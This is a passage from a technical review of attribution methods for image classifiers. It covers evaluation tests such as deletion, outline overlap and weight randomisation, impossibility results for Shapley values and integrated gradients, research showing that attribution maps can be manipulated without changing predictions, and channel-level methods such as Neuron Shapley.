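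Because ROAR retrains the network, however, it measures how much information about the class is left in the altered dataset, which may differ from what the original network used. Suppose the original network relies on ears and the map correctly marks them. With the ears blanked out, a new network can learn to use whiskers instead and lose little accuracy, so the correct map gets a poor score. The new network can also learn from the shape of the blanked area, because a grey hole in the shape of an ear still shows where the ear was.

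### Overlap with labelled objects

If people have outlined the object in each photograph, researchers can measure how much of the map falls inside the outline. Cedro and Chlebus (2026) did this in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* with GradientSHAP, which is expected gradients with noise added to the image. They also tested integrated gradients, plain gradients, Grad-CAM and a method that shuffles patches between images.

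The study used 11 networks, from DenseNet-121 with 7 million parameters to the vision transformer ViT-L/16 with 303 million. Each network learned to sort images into two classes on three datasets: chest X-rays of COVID-19 patients and others, photographs of pets, and chest X-rays with and without a collapsed lung (pneumothorax). The researchers trained every network three times with different random seeds and computed maps for 200 test images each time.

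Their main measure, relevance rank accuracy, takes as many top-ranked pixels as the outline contains and calculates the share that falls inside it. For comparison, a random ranking would score about the fraction of the image that the outline covers. The ranges below cover all 11 networks.

| Per cent | COVID-19 | Pets | Pneumothorax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of the image inside the outline | 18.1 | 29.7 | 1.4 |
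| GradientSHAP | 19.8–23.3 | 32.5–35.6 | 1.6–3.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 20.1–23.5 | 32.8–35.8 | 1.8–3.2 |
| Plain gradients | 24.7–29.6 | 32.0–36.7 | 1.4–3.3 |
| Grad-CAM | 19.5–34.9 | 31.3–45.8 | 0.9–2.4 |

GradientSHAP was only slightly better than a random ranking on the first two datasets, even though nearly all the networks classified those images with an AUC of 0.98 or more. (AUC is the probability that the network scores a random positive example above a random negative one.) For pneumothorax, the AUC was between 0.77 and 0.87, and the maps hardly marked the outlined areas.

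Low overlap may mean that the map is wrong, or that the network relies on something outside the outline, such as an artefact of the X-ray machine. The overlap measure cannot distinguish between the two. Cedro and Chlebus favour the second explanation for pneumothorax, which, if correct, would be an important warning about those networks. But their evidence fits equally well with maps too noisy to highlight a region covering 1.4 per cent of the image.

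A correct map can also score poorly if the network uses only part of the object. Suppose a pet fills 30 per cent of the photograph, and the network uses only its face, which fills 6 per cent. A correct map marks the face and gives every other pixel zero. The measure takes the top 30 per cent of the pixels, so most of them are chosen arbitrarily from those tied at zero. The expected score is about 40 per cent, not far above what the real maps achieved.

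The second measure, dual-polarity precision, averages the share of positive attribution inside the outline and the share of negative attribution outside it. GradientSHAP scored between 0.495 and 0.503 for every network on every dataset. Cedro and Chlebus treat 0.5 as the level of a random map, but a map would also score 0.5 if all its attribution, positive and negative, fell on the pet, because the two shares would be 1 and 0. The scores therefore show that positive and negative attribution were divided between object and background in nearly the same proportions, but not whether either was well placed.

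Larger networks did not consistently have better maps. The largest network scored best in 11 of 90 comparisons within network families, which covered all five attribution methods. In another 31, the differences were significant but a smaller network matched or beat the largest, and in the remaining 48 there was no significant difference. For GradientSHAP on pets, ViT-L/16 scored 32.5 per cent and the smaller ViT-B/16 scored 34.8. Most of the differences were small. Many of the maps scored close to a random ranking whatever the network's size, so the comparisons had little chance of detecting an improvement.

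GradientSHAP and integrated gradients never differed by more than 0.4 percentage points on the same network and dataset. Averaging over sampled baselines therefore barely changed where the highest-ranked pixels fell overall, although it could still have changed individual maps.

### Several measures on the same maps

*Playing the network backward* compares methods on VGG-16, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 with both kinds of test, using 565 ImageNet photographs with exact object outlines. For methods with adjustable settings, the settings were chosen on 50 other images. The comparison does not include gradient SHAP. The closest method it includes is integrated gradients with a black baseline.

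The first column below gives the share of total absolute attribution that falls on the object. The other two give results from deletion tests, which replace pixels with an average colour and record the logit, so lower is better. One test removes about 520 separate pixels at a time, in order of absolute attribution, and averages the logit over the first fifth of the process. The other removes square patches of 39 by 39 pixels, in order of their total attribution, until the whole image is gone. Brackets show 95 per cent confidence intervals.

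| Method, on ResNet-50 | Share on the object | Logit, removing pixels | Logit, removing patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.481 (0.459–0.504) | 5.91 (5.78–6.04) | 5.03 (4.90–5.15) |
| Integrated gradients | 0.510 (0.488–0.532) | 5.83 (5.69–5.96) | 4.95 (4.82–5.07) |
| SmoothGrad | 0.549 (0.530–0.569) | 5.17 (5.02–5.31) | 4.43 (4.30–4.55) |
| DeepLIFT | 0.543 (0.523–0.564) | 5.29 (5.15–5.43) | 4.52 (4.39–4.64) |
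| KernelSHAP, on 80 regions | 0.558 (0.540–0.575) | 5.81 (5.69–5.92) | 4.73 (4.60–4.85) |
| Grad-CAM | 0.664 (0.645–0.683) | 6.15 (6.03–6.26) | 4.34 (4.22–4.47) |

Integrated gradients does slightly better than the plain gradient in every column, but the intervals overlap. The paper's significance tests compare each method only with the best one, so they do not show whether this difference is due to chance. SmoothGrad does clearly better than both.

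Grad-CAM has the worst result for removing pixels and the best for removing patches, and in both columns its interval is well separated from that of integrated gradients. The two tests use the same maps, photographs and fill colour, and differ mainly in the size of the pieces they remove. Grad-CAM's map is coarse, so the first pixels removed usually form one solid area, and the rest of the object remains intact. A fine-grained map scatters its top pixels, and removing them leaves specks that can disrupt edges all over the object. Which method seems more faithful therefore depends on which test a researcher reports.

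Ranking by absolute value puts methods with signed attributions at a further disadvantage. If a map correctly gives one pixel +5 and another −4, the test removes both early. Removing the second pixel should raise the logit, which worsens the map's score.

On VGG-16, integrated gradients put more of its attribution on the object than the plain gradient did (0.550 against 0.522), but did worse when single pixels were removed (11.89 against 10.96, where lower is better). The two measures give opposite rankings even for these closely related methods. On ViT-B/16, the brightest pixel lay on the object in 51 per cent of integrated-gradients maps, 36 per cent of plain-gradient maps and 71 per cent of SmoothGrad maps.

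The comparison also measures how much a map changes when random noise is added to the photograph. On ViT-B/16, the average change was 83 per cent of the original map's size for integrated gradients and 47 per cent for SmoothGrad. A map that stayed the same for every photograph would score perfectly, so stability alone is not evidence of faithfulness. But large changes make it risky to conclude much from a single bright pixel.

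### Randomising the weights

In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed testing attribution maps by replacing a network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output towards the pixels. A map that explains what the network learned should change as the trained weights are replaced. If it barely changes, it may be showing only the edges in the photograph.

*Playing the network backward* repeated the test on all three networks. The figures are rank correlations between the absolute attributions before and after randomising every convolutional and linear layer, so values near zero are better.

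| Method | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.013 | 0.148 | −0.003 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.084 | 0.233 | 0.010 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.207 | 0.277 | 0.272 |
| Grad-CAM | −0.007 | 0.020 | not tested |

Integrated gradients keeps more of its structure than the other three methods, but this is not necessarily a fault. Its formula includes the difference between the pixel and the baseline, which doesn't depend on the weights. Suppose a linear classifier receives a half-black, half-white image, and the baseline is black. Black pixels get zero attribution under any weights, while white pixels get nonzero attribution. For two unrelated sets of random weights, the rank correlation between the absolute attributions is about 0.86, although both maps consist of exact Shapley values. With signed attributions, the expected correlation would be zero.

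Alexander Binder and colleagues criticised the randomisation test in 2023. According to *Playing the network backward*, they showed that similarity scores can stay deceptively high because randomisation preserves structure from the input and the scale of activations. The repeat of the test on the transformer also kept the trained weights that produce the attention pattern.

*Playing the network backward* also compares the calculations behind the maps. It treats attribution as a set of random routes from the class score back to the pixels and measures how much the routes overlap in two networks. After randomisation, the routes differed about as much as those of two unrelated random networks, yet on ViT-B/16 the maps computed from such routes kept a rank correlation of 0.45. A map can therefore stay similar even when the calculation behind it changes this much. The change in the routes does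 not help someone who is looking for faults in a network and sees only the map.

Cedro and Chlebus ran a milder version of this test, randomising ten layers chosen at random. Their score is 1 minus the absolute correlation between the maps before and after randomisation, so a higher score means a larger change. GradientSHAP scored between 0.77 and 0.996 across the eight networks they tested, and higher than integrated gradients on every one. Some of this lead may come from sampling, since two runs of GradientSHAP on the same network also give different maps.

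Grad-CAM changed the least of the five methods on all of those networks, but in the other study it was among the methods that changed most. The two studies randomised different layers and measured similarity differently, so how sensitive a method appears to be to the weights depends on the test.

Passing the randomisation test is weak evidence that a map shows what the network uses. A pattern of random dots that depended on the weights would also pass, because it would change completely when the weights were randomised. In Cedro and Chlebus's experiments, starting from a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet raised GradientSHAP's score on the test from 0.80 to 0.996, but its overlap with the outlined areas on the COVID-19 images fell from 21.6 to 19.8 per cent.

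### Where the tests agree

Some results hold across measures. *Playing the network backward* reports six measures of overlap or deletion for each of its three networks, so any two methods can be compared 18 times. Integrated gradients beat the plain gradient in 16 of these comparisons, but lost to SmoothGrad in 17 and to a standard form of layer-wise relevance propagation in all 18. The comparisons share photographs, so they are not independent, and some margins are small. Still, they suggest that integrated gradients at the pixels gives a noisy ranking, and that averaging over noisy copies of the image helps.

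Gradient SHAP would not necessarily do as badly. Its overlap scores almost matched those of integrated gradients in the scaling study, but using noisy copies of the image as baselines would bring it closer to SmoothGrad. Its result on a deletion test could therefore depend heavily on the background set.

The choice of baseline also mattered consistently. It determined whether integrated gradients passed on the hand-built network, and it nearly doubled a deletion-and-insertion score in the earlier test on ResNet18. Accuracy is a poor guide to overlap, since networks that classified almost perfectly produced maps that barely beat a random ranking.

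### Tests at intermediate layers

All the figures above for integrated gradients and gradient SHAP are for pixel attributions. There is much less evidence for intermediate layers, apart from comparisons on grids of photographs, where integrated gradients did better at layers closer to the final one. Object outlines can be used to test whether a layer's map is bright in the right places, but not whether the attribution went to the right channels.

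A deletion test can reset activations to their background values instead of blanking out pixels. If the activations feed directly into global average pooling and a linear layer, resetting any set of them changes the logit by exactly the sum of their attributions, so the result is known in advance. The result isn't known in advance at earlier layers, but resetting only some activations there can create combinations that no photograph produces, just as blanking out pixels can create unfamiliar images.

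In *LAYA*, Vessio (2025) changes the network so that it produces a score for each layer. An added output stage converts the activations of every layer to a common form, averages them using the scores as weights, and classifies the result. The scores differ from image to image, and Vessio reports that they closely reflect how much each layer contributes.

A layer's contribution depends on both its weight and the logit that its converted activations would give on their own. Suppose two layers have weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and their activations would give logits of 1 and 10. The first layer then contributes 0.8 to the final logit and the second contributes 2, although the second layer's weight is only a quarter as large. A layer can even lower the final logit, even though its weight is always positive.

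## What can the scores not settle even when computed exactly?

Sampling error and coarse approximation may explain some of the poor test results, but even exact scores would have other limits. Suppose two features, *x*₁ and *x*₂, are equal in every input a network will ever receive. The four functions below then give the same output on all of those inputs, but their attributions differ at the input (1, 1) with (0, 0) as the baseline.

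| Function | Output at (1, 1) | Attributions |
|---|---|---|
| *x*₁ | 1 | 1 and 0 |
| *x*₂ | 1 | 0 and 1 |
| (*x*₁ + *x*₂)/2 | 1 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| 10*x*₁ − 9*x*₂ | 1 | 10 and −9 |

All four are weighted sums, so integrated gradients and the Shapley value agree on these numbers. The Shapley value uses the network's outputs at (1, 0) and (0, 1), inputs that never occur in the data. Integrated gradients stays on the line where the two features are equal, but each partial derivative measures how the output would change if one feature changed without the other. Both methods therefore depend on how the network behaves where there are no data.

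The attributions describe both functions correctly, since the first ignores *x*₂ and the second ignores *x*₁. But both functions fit the training data equally well, so which one a network learns depends on details such as its random starting weights. Neighbouring pixels are rarely exactly equal, but they are close enough that the training data similarly don't determine how much a network relies on each one.

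*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be at once faithful to each network, stable across equally good networks, and complete, meaning that it orders every pair of features. In the example, a faithful ranking puts *x*₁ first for the first function and *x*₂ first for the second, but a stable ranking has to use the same order for both.

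### Replacements that fit the data

One reply is to use Lundberg and Lee's original definition, which requires the replacement values to fit the known features. If *x*₁ is known to be 1, then *x*₂ must also be 1. Every coalition except the empty one then has a payoff of 1, and if the average output is 0, all four functions give 1/2 to each feature. The scores no longer depend on behaviour outside the data, but no rule with that property can show which feature the network uses, because the four functions differ only outside the data.

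Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, find serious problems with both independent and conditional replacement. Independent replacement tests the network on unfamiliar inputs. Conditional replacement requires a model of how the features depend on one another for every possible set of known features, and it makes the scores depend on which features are included.

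The earlier game with a cat's ear and whiskers illustrates this second problem. The logit was 2 with the ear alone, 1 with the whiskers alone and 5 with both, which gave the ear a share of 3 and the whiskers 2. If the whiskers are listed twice, as two features that always agree, knowing one reveals the other. The ear's share then rises to 3.33, and the two copies of the whiskers get 0.83 each, or 1.67 together. With more copies, the ear's share approaches 4, although the prediction never changes. Cutting a photograph into finer pieces could shift credit in the same way.

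Kumar and colleagues discuss a proposal by Frye and colleagues to count only the orders that add causes before their effects. This could settle how to treat duplicate features if one is known to determine the other, but pixels have no obvious causal order.

### Changing the map but not the predictions

Someone who controls a network can exploit its freedom outside the data. Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, illustrate this with a bank whose loan model gives gender a weight of 0.9 and income a weight of 0.1. The bank adds the applicant's taxes as a third feature. Taxes are always 40 per cent of income, so 0.4 × income − taxes is always zero, and the bank can add 1,000 times this quantity to the score without changing any decision. For a man (coded as 1) with an income of 1, and a baseline of zero, the exact Shapley values are:

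| Model | Gender | Income | Taxes | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| Altered | 0.9 | 400.1 | −400 | 1 |

Gender now looks negligible, although it still decides most applications. Completeness holds in both rows, so checking that the scores add up correctly would not reveal the change. Treating income and taxes as a single player would reveal it, because their joint share is 0.1 in both models. For a photograph, however, nobody has a full list of the relations between its pixels.

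Anders and colleagues prove that for any classifier with bounded gradients and any chosen attribution map, there is a second classifier that gives the same outputs on all the data and has nearly the chosen map. The proof covers plain gradients, gradient × input and one form of layer-wise relevance propagation. It assumes that the data vary in only *d* directions within a space of *D* input values, with *d* much smaller than *D*. If the attributions are scaled to lie between −0.5 and 0.5, the mean squared difference between the second classifier's map and the chosen one is at most *d*/*D*. If photographs with 150,528 values varied in about 1,500 directions, the root-mean-square difference would be at most about 0.1.

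Anders and colleagues retrained networks on three sets of small images to produce attribution maps showing the number 42. The resulting maps closely resembled this target, and accuracy changed by only about 0.2 per cent. A single retrained network produced the false map with plain gradients, gradient × input and integrated gradients, although the proof does not cover integrated gradients.

The same can happen at an intermediate layer. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, retrained three ImageNet networks, in most cases lowering accuracy by about 2 percentage points. In one experiment, they made Grad-CAM maps from late in the network highlight the edge of the picture, regardless of where the object was. By their measure, this worked on 89 per cent of images for VGG-19, 97 per cent for ResNet-50 and 82 per cent for DenseNet-121.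 In another, they tried to swap the maps for an elephant and a fire engine in the same picture, which often worked on VGG-19 and ResNet-50 but almost never on DenseNet-121.

The new maps could be correct if retraining changed what the networks rely on. Heo and colleagues checked this on one altered DenseNet-121 with a deletion test. Removing pixels in the order given by the original map affected the altered network almost exactly as it had affected the original network, while the order given by the new map did worse than a random order. Retraining had apparently changed this network's map but not what the network relied on.

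SmoothGrad was harder to alter. Producing a convincing false map lowered top-5 accuracy, the share of photographs whose correct class is among the network's five best guesses, by about 10 percentage points. Expected gradients also averages over many points, so it may be harder to alter than a single gradient, but neither group tested it. Averaging doesn't always prevent manipulation, since Anders and colleagues altered the maps from integrated gradients with a single baseline.

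As a remedy, Anders and colleagues keep only the part of the map that lies along directions in which the data vary. In the opening example, the data vary only in the direction in which both features grow together, so the corrected gradients are 1/2 and 1/2 for all four functions. On images, the corrected maps were much harder to manipulate and less noisy. The reduction in noise suggests that some of the noise in ordinary maps comes from directions that training left undetermined, even when nobody has manipulated the model. Estimating the directions takes a lot of computation, about 48 hours on four graphics processors for CIFAR-10.

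### Predicting the effect of a change

A feature can have a positive attribution even when increasing it would lower the score, contrary to how people often read these attributions. Kumar and colleagues give a simple example. The function 2 − (*x* − 1)² has an average output of 0 if *x* follows a standard normal distribution. At *x* = 1 the output is 2, so the attribution is +2, but the function is at its peak and any change in *x* would lower the output.

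Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this problem is general. Suppose someone wants to distinguish between two ways in which the output might depend on a feature near its present value, such as rising and falling, and sees only the attributions. For any decision rule, let the specificity be its chance of being right about the worst-case model of the first kind, and the sensitivity its chance of being right about the worst-case model of the second kind. The theorem states that

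$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1.$$

Tossing a coin gives 1/2 + 1/2, so no rule guarantees anything better than guessing. The theorem has three conditions:

- The method is complete, and when the model is a sum of functions of one feature each, a feature's attribution depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and Shapley values with independent replacement both qualify.
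- At least some of the baseline values lie outside the range of changes in question.
- The set of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the input with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Networks with rectifiers meet this condition at moderate size.

The proof builds two models that behave differently near the input but have the same attribution. Take a baseline of 0 and an input of 1. One function rises from 0 at the baseline to 1.9 at *x* = 0.9, 2 at the input and 2.1 at *x* = 1.1. The other rises from 0 at the baseline to 2.1 at *x* = 0.9, then falls to 2 at the input and 1.9 at *x* = 1.1. Completeness forces both attributions to be 2, although one function is rising at the input and the other is falling. Bilodeau and colleagues can combine any local behaviour with any attribution by bending the function between the input and the baseline.

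The theorem covers whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether a small change would affect the output at all. The second question matters when an X-ray carries a watermark that the network should ignore. The theorem does not cover the difference between the output and the baseline output, which completeness gives exactly. The proof also does not cover conditional replacement, though Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result there. Sarpong and Commey summarise the theorem as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, but that is a different claim, because integrated gradients satisfies the theorem's requirements and still fails to answer the two questions above.

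A worst-case guarantee does not establish how often trained networks cause problems. Bilodeau and colleagues also considered a simple family of random one-variable functions, for which the attribution and the slope differ in sign more than a quarter of the time. They then tested trained networks on three sets of small images, changing single pixels by up to 10 per cent of their range. Integrated gradients and SHAP performed close to chance, but so did plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME, which fits a simple linear model around the input. The image results are therefore no evidence that completeness caused the poor performance, and few people use a map to study a single pixel. On tabular data, the simpler methods sometimes did much better than SHAP and integrated gradients.

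Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing the question first, then a method that answers it. If the question concerns a very small change, the plain gradient is the right method, even though it fails to credit a saturated feature. For larger changes, they suggest running the network on many changed inputs. By their estimate, about 20,000 runs would detect a dependence on a ten-pixel watermark with over 90 per cent probability, assuming that the output cannot change too steeply. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels.

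One can also choose a baseline to match the question. For example, one can use the same X-ray without its watermark as the baseline to find out what the watermark adds to a score. All other pixels then get zero, and the watermark's attributions add up to exactly the change in score. Running the network on the two images gives the same total with less computation, so the map is useful only for dividing that total among the watermark's pixels.

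### Importance without influence

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, object that Shapley values can give credit to features that play no part in a prediction. Their example is a function of three features that are each 0 or 1. The output equals *x*₂ if *x*₁ is 1 and *x*₃ if *x*₁ is 0. At the input (1, 0, 1), the output is therefore *x*₂, which is 0, and changing *x*₃ alone has no effect.

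Huang and Marques-Silva compute Shapley values with all eight inputs equally likely. The last column gives integrated gradients for the smooth version of the function, *x*₁*x*₂ + (1 − *x*₁)*x*₃, with a baseline of (0, 0, 0).

| Feature | Role at (1, 0, 1) | Shapley value | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x*₁ | selects *x*₂ | −1/4 | −1/2 |
| *x*₂ | sets the output to 0 | −3/8 | 0 |
| *x*₃ | none | +1/8 | +1/2 |

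Both methods give the unused feature positive credit, and integrated gradients gives it more than *x*₂, whose value matches the baseline. A relevant feature can also get no credit. At (1, 1, 1), *x*₁ has a Shapley value of zero, although *x*₁ and *x*₂ together guarantee an output of 1. Learning *x*₁ raises the expected output by 1/4 if only *x*₂ is known and lowers it by 1/4 if only *x*₃ is known, and these contributions cancel.

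*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) later proved that such cases exist for any number of yes-or-no features, not just in one small function. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, extended the argument to features with more values and to classifiers with more than two classes. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) stresses that these are defects of the exact scores, not errors in particular software tools.

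The scores nevertheless correctly measure how much learning a feature's value changes the expected output, averaged over coalitions. Before the switch is known, learning that *x*₃ is 1 raises the expected output from 1/2 to 3/4, and *x*₃ gets its score from coalitions like this one. Huang and Marques-Silva count a feature as relevant only if it belongs to a minimal set of features whose values guarantee the output, so a feature can be informative on average without being relevant in their sense.

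Choosing a background set that matches the question solves part of the problem. If all the background inputs have *x*₁ = 1, the unused feature gets zero and *x*₂ gets all the attribution. But *x*₁ also gets zero, because it no longer varies in the comparison.

*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) traces the misleading scores to coalitions that should not count. Another response is to keep Shapley's rule but change the game, so that a coalition's payoff is 1 if its values guarantee the output and 0 otherwise. At (1, 0, 1), the shares are then 1/2, 1/2 and 0, as the critics want. *The Explanation Game* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) likewise concludes that Shapley values can stay if the scores are redefined. For photographs, the guarantee-based game would probably be useless as well as infeasible. A guarantee must hold for every possible setting of the remaining pixels, so it might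 require nearly the whole image.

Kumar and colleagues also question Shapley's linearity axiom, without which other rules would satisfy the remaining axioms too. They argue that adding two games together has little meaning in itself. Combining games is useful in a classifier, however, because the difference between two logits shows which class the network scores higher. The axiom is therefore easier to defend for logits than for model outputs in general.

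### What a sum hides

A single number per feature cannot show how features work together. Suppose the output is 1 if exactly one of two patches is present and 0 otherwise. When both are present, each has a Shapley value of zero, even though removing either one would change the output from 0 to 1. The value is zero because adding a patch first raises the output by 1 and adding it second lowers the output by 1, and these average to zero. Integrated gradients also gives both patches zero for the smooth version, *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 2*x*₁*x*₂.

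Reporting the interaction between the patches reveals the difference. For patches A and B, it is the part of their joint effect that is not the sum of their separate effects:

$$I_{AB} = v(\{A,B\}) - v(\{A\}) - v(\{B\}) + v(\varnothing).$$

The first two rows below are the two games from earlier that produced identical maps.

| Game | A alone | B alone | Both | Interaction | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
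| The patches reinforce each other | 2 | 1 | 5 | +2 | 3 and 2 |
| Either patch nearly suffices | 5 | 4 | 5 | −4 | 3 and 2 |
| The patches cancel | 1 | 1 | 0 | −2 | 0 and 0 |

A positive interaction means the patches add more together than separately, and a negative one means they overlap or cancel. In each row, the Shapley value gives each patch its separate effect plus half of the interaction.

Pairwise interactions are not always enough to show how features combine. Kumar and colleagues consider a product of independent features that average zero, for which every feature gets an equal share of the output whatever its value. For *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃ at (10, 1, 1), each gets 10/3, although raising the first feature by 1 would add only 1 to the output and raising either of the others by 1 would add 10. With a baseline of zero, every pairwise interaction is also zero, because the output stays at zero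 until all three features are present. Only a three-way interaction would show that the features act together.

The number of interactions also grows quickly as the image is divided more finely. A photograph cut into 49 squares has 1,176 pairs of squares, while one with 50,176 pixels has about 1.26 billion pairs of pixels. Reporting interactions is therefore practical only for a few large regions, or for pairs that someone has a reason to examine.

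### The same problems among activations

The dependence on impossible inputs can be worse at an intermediate layer. The layer in SHAP's PyTorch example has 1,605,632 activations, all computed from 150,528 pixel values. The activations can therefore move in at most 150,528 independent directions, or about 9 per cent of the total. The rest of the network, *G*, could behave differently in all the other directions without changing the output for any image, including images of pure noise.

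Conductance has the same problem because, although it uses only activations that real images produce, it still takes the gradient for one activation at a time. If two units always have equal activations and *G* depends on only one of them, that unit gets all the credit, and a different *G* with identical outputs could give all the credit to the other. Conditional replacement would remove this difference, but it requires a model of which activations occur together.

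The impossibility theorem also applies in the middle of a network, where *G* still contains several layers of rectifiers and can represent many different functions. It does not apply where *G* is a weighted sum, as it is just before the logits. There, dividing an activation's attribution by the activation's difference from the baseline gives its weight, which exactly predicts the effect of changing that activation.

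Interactions among activations also disappear at that point, but only because earlier layers have already combined the evidence. If a unit becomes active only when both the ear and the whiskers are present, its score includes their interaction but doesn't show that both were required. Testing that requires covering the ear and the whiskers in turn and checking whether the unit still responds.

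## Can scores for channels show what the network recognised?

Checking whether a unit responds to an ear first requires finding that unit among thousands. A map over positions doesn't help, because it adds up all the channels at each position. A bright cell over a cat's ear shows where the network detected something, which could be the ear's outline, its colour or the texture of its fur.

The same attributions can also be added up over positions, which gives each channel a score. In the earlier comparison with Grad-CAM, two channels at two positions shared a total of 5 points:

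| | Left | Right | Channel's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First channel | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Second channel | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Position's share | 4 | 1 | 5 |

The map shows the bottom row, and the last column gives the channel scores. Both add up to 5. SHAP's Keras example would have 128 channel scores. As with the scores for positions, positive and negative attributions can cancel, and the sum can differ from the Shapley value of the whole channel treated as a single player.

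A channel's score doesn't show what the channel responds to. People usually work this out by looking at the images that activate the channel most strongly.

### Scores for a whole class

Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018), in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, scored units over many images at once. With *H* as the part of the network before the chosen layer and *G* as the part after it, the influence of unit *j* is its average gradient over a distribution *P* of images:

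$$\chi_j = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\left[\frac{\partial G}{\partial h_j}\bigl(H(x)\bigr)\right].$$

*P* can be a single image, all photographs of cats or a whole dataset. The output of *G* can be one class score or the difference between two. The formula leaves out the change in activation, so the influences are not complete. Leino and colleagues see no reason to require completeness, because they want to measure how sensitive the output is to each unit, not to divide the output among the units.

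The scores were tested on VGG-16 by switching off units in the first fully connected layer, starting with the most influential. Rankings averaged over a class worked almost as well as rankings made separately for each photograph. The same was not true of pixels ranked by integrated gradients, which is unsurprising, since a feature such as a pelican's beak can appear anywhere in the picture.

They also built small classifiers for single classes by keeping only the units with the strongest positive and negative influence and setting the rest to zero. The table gives recall, the share of a class's photographs that each classifier recognised. None of the classifiers produced a false positive.

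| Class | Full network | Units chosen by influence | Units chosen by activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chainsaw | 14% | 71% | 21% |
| Bonnet | 62% | 92% | 77% |
| Park bench | 52% | 71% | 63% |
| Sloth bear | 36% | 75% | 44% |
| Pelican | 65% | 95% | 79% |

The best classifiers used less than a quarter of the layer's 4,096 units, and as few as 1 per cent were enough to match the full network. The gain over the full network comes partly from discarding units, which also removes much of the evidence for the other 999 classes. The comparison with activation is more informative. A unit can be very active without affecting the class score, and classifiers whose units were chosen by average activation needed at least half the layer to match the full network. With about 1 per cent of the units, they recognised nothing.

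To find out what distinguishes a sports car from a convertible, Leino and colleagues scored the channels of a middle layer by their influence on the difference between the two class scores. They then traced the top channel back to the pixels, which highlighted the car's roof in most of the photographs. "Roof" is their interpretation of the highlighted pixels, but a plausible one. The ordinary "sports car" score had instead picked out a wheel and the side of the car.

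### Neuron Shapley

Gradients measure the effect of small changes, but removing a channel is a large change. In *Neuron Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou (2020) treated the filters themselves as players and scored all 17,216 filters before the logits in Inception-v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. The value of a set of filters is the network's accuracy when only those filters work normally. Every other filter outputs its average over a set of validation images, which keeps the signal to later layers at its usual level. Accuracy is an average over images and Shapley values are linear, so a filter's score is the average of its scores for single images.

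Ghorbani and Zou estimated the values by removing filters in random orders. They used two shortcuts, each of which made the calculation about ten times faster. They stopped following an order once accuracy had collapsed, and they stopped sampling a filter once it was clear whether it belonged in the top 100.

| Filters removed from Inception-v3 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 74% |
| 20 at random | 74% |
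| 10 with the highest Shapley values | 38% |
| 20 with the highest Shapley values | 8% |

Removing the top 30 filters ranked by Neuron Shapley reduced the network's accuracy to chance. Ranking filters by conductance, the earlier method that traces credit through the units, meant removing about twice as many for the same effect. This test favours Neuron Shapley, which computes its scores by removing filters. Conductance divides up the network's scores for individual images and was not designed to predict its accuracy after filters are removed.

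More of the top 100 filters were in early layers, where the most important ones respond to simple properties such as black against white or vertical stripes. A network without them may fail on almost any photograph, so their importance for accuracy is weak evidence of what the network recognised in a particular photograph.

Ghorbani and Zou got more specific results when they used recall on a single class as the payoff and excluded the filters that mattered most for overall accuracy. Removing 40 filters chosen this way badly damaged recognition of the chosen class (zebras, carousels, police vans or dumbbells) but left overall performance intact. One of the two zebra filters they examined responds to diagonal stripes. One of the two dumbbell filters responds to the shape of a dumbbell, and the other responds to people with visible arms, probably because the training photographs often show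 someone lifting dumbbells.

The payoff can also measure a fault in the network. Ghorbani and Zou trained SqueezeNet, a smaller network, to classify faces by gender, then scored its filters by their effect on accuracy across a balanced set of faces. Removing the filters with the most negative values raised accuracy for black women from 54.7 to 81.9 per cent, and overall accuracy from 84.9 to 91.7 per cent. Choosing filters by conductance instead raised overall accuracy only to 88.7 per cent and required removing 105 filters, many more than with Neuron Shapley.

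In another test, the payoff was the success of an attack that makes Inception-v3 misclassify slightly altered images, minus the network's accuracy on unaltered ones. The resulting filter scores had a rank correlation of only 0.3 with the scores for accuracy. A filter's importance therefore depends heavily on the payoff, even when the network and the rule for sharing credit stay the same.

### From a region to its units, and from a channel to its region

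To find the units behind a bright region of a pixel map, Lundstrom and colleagues add up the part of each unit's conductance that comes from the region's pixels. To avoid computing a derivative for every pair of pixel and unit, they change all the region's pixels slightly at once and record how the activations respond. Let *d* equal the image minus the baseline inside the region and zero outside it. With *N* points γₖ on the line from baseline to image, a simplified form of their calculation is

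$$C_{S,j} \approx \sum_{k=1}^{N} \frac{\partial G}{\partial h_j}\bigl(H(\gamma_k)\bigr)\,\Bigl[h_j\bigl(\gamma_k + \tfrac{d}{N}\bigr) - h_j(\gamma_k)\Bigr].$$

Each point takes two forward passes and one backward pass, however many pixels the region contains.

They tried this with a 152-layer ResNet on a photograph of two traffic lights. Most of the attribution was on the right-hand light, and the network's confidence was 0.981. They then set the top 1 per cent of units in a convolutional layer to zero. When they chose the units by ordinary conductance, confidence fell to 0.939 and the attributions scattered. The attribution moved to the left-hand light, and confidence rose to 0.996, when they instead chose the units responsible for the right-hand light.

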